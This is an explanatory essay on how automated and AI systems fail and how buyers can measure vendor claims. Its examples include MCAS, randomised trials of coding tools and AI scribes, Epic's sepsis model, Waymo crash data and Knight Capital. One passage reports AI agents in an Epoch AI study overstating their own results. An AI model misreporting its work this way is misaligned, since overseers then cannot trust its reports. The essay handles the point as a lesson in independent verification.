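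Investigators disagreed about the second crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS had started the emergency, but argued that the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures. Dekker and Woods object that people who work out a recovery afterwards have time and knowledge that the crew lacked. The aircraft may have been recoverable, but if a design requires a nearly faultless response within minutes, amid conflicting warnings, crews will sometimes fail to give one.

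Dekker and Woods call automation of this kind "wrong, strong and silent". MCAS was wrong because its model of the aircraft did not match the real aircraft, strong because it could overpower the crew's corrections, and silent because the crew had no indication of what was moving the stabiliser. It was also difficult to direct, since the crew could not turn it off without losing electric trim. Many people said that the automation had not failed, because they counted only the control software as part of it, not the sensor, the warnings or the pilots' controls.

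Another reading is that Boeing made an ordinary engineering mistake, which a second sensor would have fixed. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, and that alone would probably have prevented both accidents. It also activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. Dekker and Woods reply that such repairs deal with one case at a time, while companies keep giving authority to other systems that can fail in the same way. The other two changes support their argument, because they protect the crew even if the readings are wrong for a reason nobody foresaw.

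### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues looked for such patterns across their eighteen aviation cases, using "automation centered process tracing". This method follows the automation's behaviour through each event, whereas an ordinary investigation often follows the crew's decisions. They traced how mismatches developed between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how those mismatches were resolved. Woods lists six findings, each of which suggests a question for anyone buying an automated system.

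| Finding | Question for the maker |
|---|---|
| Automated systems can interfere with the crew and with one another, and one can hide another's fault | Can the operator see that one part is compensating for another? |
| Systems that are supposed to limit failures can fail too, by missing a problem or raising a false alarm | What will the operator believe if the alarm is wrong? |
| Connections between systems can spread a failure | Which functions depend on the same sensor or data? |
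| Faults become harder to diagnose as the automation becomes more complex | Can the operator find the cause when many alerts sound together? |
| Crews struggle to keep the automation's settings in step with events, and may receive control late and abruptly | Who controls each function now, and when did that last change? |
| Time limits how crews can respond, and misbehaving automation can speed events up | How long does the operator have in the worst case? |

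MCAS fits most of these findings. An aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor also affects other instruments, so one bad reading can cause a misleading set of warnings as well as an unwanted movement.

Rayo and colleagues chose cases in which something had gone wrong, which limits what their findings can prove. Suppose hidden mode changes contributed to 12 of 18 accidents. If such changes also occur on two-thirds of uneventful flights, their presence does not distinguish the accidents from those flights. Eighteen accident cases also cannot show how often automation prevents accidents, because accident files rarely include flights on which it did. The study is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they unfold, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they happen.

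Woods and Sarter partly make up for this, since they also watched crews in simulators and asked pilots about routine flights. They found similar coordination problems there, mostly without serious consequences.

### Whether a person improves the result

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although companies often assume that the pair will do better than either. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision, and pairs did better at creating content. Combining the two helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

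A calculation shows why adding a person can lower the score. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = a(1-r) + (1-a)c$$

The team beats the AI only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 92.3%. If a new version is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 96.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to get wrong. The reviewer may still be worth having if the corrected errors include fatal drug doses and the new ones only lead to a second blood test. A company therefore has to consider how much harm the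 mistakes do as well as how many there are.

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors than they would without the machine's advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to follow its suggestion even when other information contradicts it. If *c* falls to 10% and *r* stays at 3%, the reviewer lowers even the 90% AI's accuracy to 88.3%.

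Older experiments with autopilots suggest that workload matters too. Bainbridge describes work in which people performed better with manual control when controlling one simple thing, but an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Woods reports that AI advice similarly both helped and harmed as problems became harder, and says that adding explanations did not improve how well people and the AI performed together.

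### Showing the next action

An explanation of why a decision is good may persuade people without telling them what to expect. Operators first need to know what the machine is doing now, what it will do next and how to stop it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that an interface has to convey this both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still causes trouble.

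A delivery robot's display could show its next turn, the reason for any stop, and what will happen if nobody responds. An AI agent that manages files could list every file it plans to delete before deleting any. Terraform, a widely used program for setting up cloud servers, already lists what it will create, change and destroy so that a person can review the plan before it is carried out. Such a list is useful only if people read it. Someone who has to approve 200 harmless commands a day will probably start approving them without looking, so the agent should require separate approval for the few commands it cannot undo.

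The display also has to show how hard the machine is working. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. If one of a robot's motors is losing power, the software can drive the others harder and keep the robot on course, so nothing looks wrong until the robot stops on a hill. Woods recommends tracking "capacity for maneuver", meaning how much room a system still has to respond. An operator who sees that the remaining motors are at 90% of their limit can bring the robot back before it gets stuck.

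A company can test all of this before release by putting operators in a simulator, freezing the scene without warning, covering the screens and asking them what the machine is doing, what it will do next and how to stop it. If a third of the operators give the wrong answer, the company has found a fault in the display or the training.

### Handing over control in time

A machine that asks for help has to leave the person enough time to give it:

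$$\text{time available} \geq \text{time to notice} + \text{time to understand} + \text{time to act}$$

Suppose a remote operator takes 30 seconds to answer a robot's call, 20 more to understand the scene and 5 to steer. The robot can wait those 55 seconds on an empty pavement, but not on a road crossing where the lights change in 15 seconds, so there it must be able to finish crossing by itself or not start. If a car is travelling at 90 km/h and its driver needs 10 seconds to take over, the car must be able to drive safely for at least another 250 metres after alerting the driver.

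Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, apply similar reasoning to a hypothetical AI that suggests landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Even a good suggestion has no benefit if the controller can't understand it in time. After this happens several times, some controllers may ignore the system and others may accept its suggestions without understanding them. The designers would have to measure how long controllers take to understand a suggestion on a busy shift, because taking a minute may cause no trouble in a quiet demonstration.

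When the machine hands over control, it should report what it has been doing, what has gone wrong and how much time is left. It also needs a safe response in case nobody takes over. A pavement robot can pull over and stop, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its automation should warn the crew while it can still control the aircraft, rather than waiting until it has to disconnect.

Designers also have to decide whether the operator's command or the system's takes effect when the two conflict. MCAS could restart after the crew had countered it, and stopping it also disabled their electric trim. A safer arrangement gives each function one controller at a time, shows who or what that controller is, and provides an off switch that disables nothing else the operator needs. Once someone has switched a function off, only a person should be able to turn it back on.

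However, a pilot's commands should not always take priority over the machine's. An automatic brake that needs a person's approval will often act too late. If designers let a machine override people, they should limit how hard and how long it can act on a single source of information, and tell people in advance that it may override them.

### When removing the operator is safer

Some engineers argue that people are so bad at supervising machines that it would be safer to stop asking them to. In 2003 automated Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Breaking Defense quotes an American general who later described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a similar job. The aviation researcher Immanuel Barshi distinguishes people who are "in the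 loop", with direct control, from those who are "on the loop" and only supervise. On this view, a half-automated car may be worse than either an ordinary car or one that never needs its driver, because the driver loses practice but is still responsible for the car.

Bainbridge's answer depends on how quickly the system fails and whether it can stop safely.

| Situation | Better arrangement |
|---|---|
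| Stopping is simple and cheap | The machine stops itself |
| The failure develops within seconds | A reliable automatic response; if none is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system |
| The failure takes several minutes and the system cannot simply stop | A practised operator with good displays |
| A quick human response can buy time | An operator who has rehearsed that response often in a realistic simulator |

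Delivery robots belong mostly in the first row, which is why a remote operator can look after several. A spacecraft near another planet may also have to operate without human help, because signals from Earth arrive too late. Bradshaw and colleagues mention NASA's Remote Agent, which engineers designed for that reason.

The case for removing the operator depends on the machine being able to detect its own failures. MCAS could not, and a pilotless aircraft with the same function and faulty sensor would have had nobody to counteract it. Removing the driver from a car also moves work to other people, who must maintain the car and respond when it needs help.

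Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person does the work and the machine monitors. With automatic emergency braking, for example, the driver stays in practice, and the computer does the vigilance task that people do badly. If the system never activates, the driver is still driving, but a false alarm from a manhole cover can stop the car on an empty road.

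## Measuring the difference between claim and result

To find out whether a product does what its seller claims, a buyer has to compare the results people get with it to the results they would have had without it. Nobody can observe both for the same piece of work, so a good trial has to estimate the results without the product.

### An office tries an invoice agent

Suppose an accounting office tries an AI agent that enters invoices into its books. The seller charges $1.20 per invoice and claims that the agent saves ten minutes on each one. All the figures in this example are invented.

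Before anyone uses the agent, the office records a baseline of 12 minutes per invoice for its clerks. It can't rely on asking the clerks later how long the work used to take, because people are poor judges of such changes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a study of 252 doctors who used an AI note-taking tool. In that study, 86.5% of the doctors thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their impressions had no overall association with the measured change.

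During the trial month, the office tosses a coin for each invoice to decide whether the clerk may use the agent. The invoices done without it are the control group. They take 11 minutes each, one minute less than the old baseline, because a large supplier has just switched to a simpler form. If the office had compared the agent only with the old baseline, it would have credited the agent with that minute.

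The office measures minutes per invoice because the claim uses that unit. It also counts the time people spend checking the agent's entries, correcting them, and dealing with errors found after the office pays the bill.

| Minutes per invoice | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the data | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Checking the agent's entries | 0 | 3.0 |
| Repairing entries (10% of invoices, 15 minutes each) | 0 | 1.5 |
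| Errors found after payment (60 minutes each; 0.5% of invoices without the agent, 1% with it) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 11.0 | 7.1 |

The agent saves 3.9 minutes per invoice and the seller claims 10, so the gap is 10 − 3.9 = 6.1 minutes. The seller's figure matches the old 12 minutes minus the 2 minutes of data entry that remain, but it leaves out all the work the clerks now do because of the agent.

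The office can then work out whether the agent is worth its fee:

$$\text{net benefit} = N\,[\,w\,(t_0 - t_1) - f\,]$$

Here *N* is the number of invoices, *w* the cost per minute of a clerk's time, *t*₀ and *t*₁ the minutes per invoice without and with the agent, and *f* the fee per invoice. With 1,000 invoices a month and clerks who cost $0.50 a minute ($30 an hour), the office gains 1,000 × (0.50 × 3.9 − 1.20) = $750 a month.

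The average also doesn't show who gains. Suppose new clerks handle half the invoices and experienced clerks the other half. The agent cuts the new clerks' time from 15 minutes to 7, but raises the experienced clerks' time from 7 minutes to 7.2, because checking an entry takes them longer than typing it. If only the new clerks use the agent, the office gains 500 × (0.50 × 8 − 1.20) = $1,400 a month, nearly twice as much as when all the clerks use it.

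Lobentanzer cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Most of the gain went to less experienced workers, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes did worse work. The office should choose the groups it will compare before the trial starts, because if it tries enough ways of dividing its staff afterwards, one will show a large difference by chance.

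### METR's trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the evaluator METR, applied most of this procedure to programmers. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can both rise without anyone getting more done when AI writes wordier code or people split their work into smaller pieces. METR instead measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had defined in advance.

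Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects, on which they had worked for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use it. Most of them used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The result was the percentage change in average time:

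$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

The developers expected *S* to be −24%, meaning that AI would save about a quarter of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning expected −39% and −38%. The measured value was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, not the 76 the developers had expected. Their forecast was off by 43 percentage points and had the wrong sign. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

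Screen recordings show that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Lobentanzer concludes that this extra work caused the slowdown. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Becker and colleagues name five likely contributors, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the size of the projects, and warn that the trial was too small to separate their effects.

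Other trials had found that AI made programmers faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a single complex task and estimated that AI features made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. In another experiment that Lobentanzer cites, freelancers wrote a small, standard program 56% faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated the gain at only about 35%. So people misjudge the effect in both directions. The trials also measured different things, since AI help benefits a newcomer doing a self-contained exercise more than someone who has worked on the same million lines of code for years.

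### What newer tools changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task on their own. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' estimate is far from the 19% slowdown in the first experiment (2% to 39%).

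METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Task times had become difficult to measure too, because developers often work on something else while waiting for an agent.

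*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a productivity gain of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially. The developers' expectations therefore gave some indication of where AI helps, but were a poor guide to how much it helps.

Developers' estimates have grown much faster than the measured gains. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and doing work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly, METR suggests, because they remembered the earlier trial. The early-2025 slowdown had probably disappeared by the end of that year, but neither experiment supports a threefold speedup. Both experiments used tools that developers have since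 replaced.

If a company expects its staff to refuse to work without a tool, it can introduce the tool to one team at a time, in random order. Teams still waiting serve as the control group, and nobody has to give up the tool after getting used to it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

### Five minutes per encounter

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the notes. Microsoft advertises "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average" for its scribe, *DAX Copilot*. The figure is the average saving reported in a survey of 879 clinicians who were using the product in July 2024.

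*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors in 14 specialties received DAX, Nabla (a rival product) or no scribe for two months. Computer logs recorded how long they spent writing notes. Nabla reduced this time by 9.5% compared with the control group. The estimate for DAX was a 1.7% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the trial detected no effect of DAX on note time.

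EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports the savings in time, as the claim does: Nabla saved 23 seconds per note and DAX saved 5 seconds. If 23 seconds is 9.5% of the time a note takes, a note takes about four minutes, so no product could save five minutes on it. Microsoft's five-minute figure must then include other work or be wrong. Microsoft does not specify in the advertisement which work it counts, so a hospital would have to ask before it could check the claim.

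Doctors also used the scribes in only a minority of visits, 33.5% for DAX and 29.5% for Nabla. If the whole saving came from those visits, DAX saved about 15 seconds in each and Nabla about 78. A doctor who intends to use the scribe with every patient may care about these larger numbers, but a hospital that buys licences for all its doctors needs the average over all visits.

Time saved during the working day can also be offset by more work after hours. Lobentanzer cites a study of 99 clinicians in which DAX users spent about 46 seconds less per patient on documentation but more time on records after hours. A hospital that measured only the working day would have recorded the saving and missed the increase.

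Some results for the scribes are better. Doctors with either product reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. This may be a real benefit even if the work takes as long as before, and some of METR's developers also found AI less tiring. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the finding. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a stepped-wedge trial in which scribes cut documentation by 0.36 hours a day without making the notes worse. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is about one minute per patient. A hospital might reasonably pay for that saving and for less exhausted doctors, but it should not schedule appointments as if scribes saved five minutes per patient.

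### How many sepsis alerts are true

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested that version on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows what share of patients with sepsis a model flags, and what share of those without it the model wrongly flags, at every alert threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6,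 or 0.83. A model that assigns scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Epic and Michigan differ mainly over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated them from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores from after the intervention, because a warning is no use once doctors are already treating the patient. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Later outside tests gave results similar to Michigan's, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined result of 0.65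 for three of them.

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true, and the AUROC does not answer that. The answer depends on three other numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not, and prevalence is the share of all patients who get sepsis. Then

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

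At the threshold used in the Michigan study, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of about 83%, and sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations. In 1,000 hospitalisations, the model would therefore flag 22 of the 66 with sepsis and miss the other 44. It would also flag about 159 of the 934 without sepsis. Of the 181 alerts, 22, or 12%, would be correct, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

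The result looks worse against the baseline, because doctors were already recognising many of these patients themselves. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to deal with 6,971 alerts to reach them, or about 38 for each patient the doctors might have treated too late.

### Version 2 at four health systems

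Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so on this measure the gap had closed, and at two systems the model did better than in Epic's tests. The new version also beat the old one at every site.

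For each site, Wong and colleagues chose the threshold at which the model catches 60% of the cases it scores.

| Health system | AUROC | Specificity | Patients with sepsis | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

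MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are true than of Oregon's, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. A hospital that chose a model by its AUROC alone might get more false alarms than it expected. The score threshold that catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so one hospital can't copy another's setting.

The 60% figure excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model detects there from 60% to about 42%.

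The result also depends on the unit of evaluation. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so testers can check whether it ever warned about a patient who later had sepsis, or whether each score was right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the same version had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one when each score counts separately. The result per stay is relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the result per score to one that pages a nurse for every alert.

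Doctors' responses to an alert can also make it look accurate. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring. But even an accurate alert saves lives only if it leads to earlier treatment, and they did not measure whether fewer patients died.

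Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatment, is a well-known case of people comparing figures that aren't directly comparable. IBM publicised agreement of up to 96% between the program and a panel of doctors on lung cancer. Lobentanzer reports that a later Korean study found 48.9% agreement on colon cancer. The 47-point gap is not a like-for-like comparison, because the cancers, the doctors and the national guidelines all differed. Agreement in the Korean study also rose to 65.8% when the researchers included treatments that Watson listed only "for consideration". The fairest conclusion is that IBM's figure was a poor guide to the agreement a Korean hospital would see. Neither figure measures whether patients did better, since the doctors could also have been wrong.

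### Waymo's crash record

Some systems perform well when measured carefully. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers did. The researchers work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable.

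*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurers' institute IIHS, compares the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars with that of human drivers. The main difficulty was that a company running driverless cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about, which were 22% of the total. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That is 68% below the human rate, which works out at about 4 per million.

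The true difference may be larger, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a human driver should have reported, but only the human drivers' crashes that were reported. The result also varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where there were few crashes. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

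Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over that distance on similar streets, and Waymo's cars had about three. Even if the estimate for human drivers were double the true number, the difference would be too large to be due to chance.

A system can have a good crash rate and still have a specific fault that rarely causes a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars could pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars.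 The update therefore failed to eliminate the problem, but these incidents don't establish that the rate went up, because Waymo was also driving many more miles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has not reached a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut. A stalled car can block a whole street without injuring anyone, so the event hardly affects the injury rate. Anyone deciding whether to allow such cars in a city therefore also needs a measure of obstruction, such as hours of blocked road per million miles, and a count of traffic offences around school buses. The crash record is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people.

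### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) measures the share of freelance projects on which an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's, a unit that a customer would recognise. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, and the best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%.

A net-benefit sum shows how much this changes for a customer. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours, a person needs one hour to check an agent's attempt, and a freelancer does the project from scratch if the attempt fails. The customer saves time when

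$$p \times 10 > 1$$

where *p* is the agent's success rate, so the agent has to succeed in more than 10% of projects. For 100 projects, an agent with a rate of 2.5% costs 100 hours of checking and saves 25, which is a loss of 75 hours. At 41.3%, it saves 413 hours for the same 100 hours of checking, a net gain of 313. Someone who tried agents in late 2025 and sensibly gave up would get the opposite result a year later. The sum assumes that the person who checks can tell good work from bad in an hour, which is easier with a logo than with a financial model.

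### When an agent reports its own results

An agent may overstate its own success, so a customer who asks it whether it succeeded, to save the hour of checking, could be misled. The research group Epoch AI tested how far such reports can be trusted in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their findings in their reports.

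Anyone who had only the reports would have overestimated both models. Epoch AI could correct the reports because it measured the models' methods against a baseline, the human method. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that a model can invent such a method.

An agent's report comes from the same system that did the work, so if the agent misunderstood the task or misread an experiment, the report will usually contain the same mistake. Training may also have rewarded the agent for reports that people liked. Even without such training, developers in METR's study believed AI tools had cut their working time by 20% when the tools had increased it by 19%, so a human reviewer's impression can't replace timing the work either.

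The agent's report is still useful as a list of things to check. If an agent writes that it has processed 400 invoices without an error, the office can count the invoices in its own accounts, draw 50 at random, and have a clerk enter them again without seeing the agent's version. If the clerk finds errors in 3 of the 50, the estimated error rate is 6%, or about 24 of the 400 invoices. The agent must not choose the sample or have permission to change the records from which it is drawn.

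## Releasing in stages and being able to stop

Even a careful trial can miss a fault, and a company may discover one only when the system is already doing damage. The amount of damage depends on how harmful each action is, how fast the system acts and how long people take to stop it:

$$\text{expected loss} \approx \text{harm per action} \times \text{actions per minute} \times \text{minutes until the system stops}$$

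The average loss once a fault has begun is the loss per error, times the number of errors per minute, times the number of minutes before someone stops the system. Suppose an office's invoice agent starts paying some invoices twice. If it makes three double payments a minute at $200 each, and nobody notices for an hour, the office overpays by 200 × 3 × 60 = $36,000. Halving any of the three terms halves the loss, so the office can limit the damage without knowing in advance what will go wrong.

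| Safeguard | Term it reduces | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Small first release | Actions per minute | For the first week, it handles one supplier's invoices |
| Limit on each action | Harm per action | A person approves any payment above $500 |
| Limit on the total | Minutes | It stops once it has paid out $5,000 in an hour |
| Reversible actions | Harm per action | Payments wait a day before they leave the bank |
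| Alarm | Minutes | A clerk gets a message when an invoice number appears twice |
| Prior authority to stop | Minutes | Any clerk may switch the agent off without asking |

The limit on the total would stop the double payments within nine minutes, even if whoever set it never thought of them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm collapsed.

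Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Orders carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight reused this flag to switch on the new code.

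Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on after that, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. Knight did not release the new function in stages, however. The exchange's programme had not yet started, so all eight servers received its orders for the first time on the same morning. Knight could have begun with one customer's orders, though this would have revealed the mistake only if some of them had gone to the server the technician had missed.

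From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so the company had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost any money.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight lost more than $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by accident. In terms of the loss relation,

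$$\$115 \text{ per trade} \times 89{,}000 \text{ trades per minute} \times 45 \text{ minutes} \approx \$460 \text{ million}$$

or about $10 million a minute. These are averages, and the real loss did not grow so evenly, because Knight's own orders moved prices. In 37 of the shares, it accounted for more than half of all trading. But the calculation shows that the typical trade did little harm, so a limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped. Knight needed to reduce the number of trades or the number of minutes.

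### Why the staff did not stop it sooner

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account combined positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

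By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At almost $150 million a minute, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the position, an automatic stop at $2 million would have kept the loss to roughly $140,000.

The router had no automatic stop, so somebody had to decide to disconnect it. Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved strangely and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market, so the technicians looked for the cause while it went on trading. David Woods adds that they took time to decide to involve senior managers, who then had to authorise the stop. The router normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so it is understandable that nobody wanted to switch it off on a hunch.

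One attempted repair made matters worse by increasing the number of trades per minute. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but customers' orders still carried the reused flag, which now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad release and often helps, but a company that plans to rely on it should test the old version with the new inputs before releasing the new one.

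Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, equal to little more than a minute of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### How small the first release should be

A small first release limits the damage, but it can be too small to reveal the fault. Suppose customers give an agent 100,000 tasks a day, a faulty new version ruins one task in 1,000, and the company needs a day to notice and withdraw it. The new version ruins about 100 tasks if everyone gets it at once, but only about one if 1% of customers get it.

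However, there is a 37% chance that it will ruin none of the first day's 1,000 tasks, in which case the company will release it to everyone. After three days and 3,000 tasks, the chance that it has ruined none falls to 5%, which is the 3/*n* rule again.

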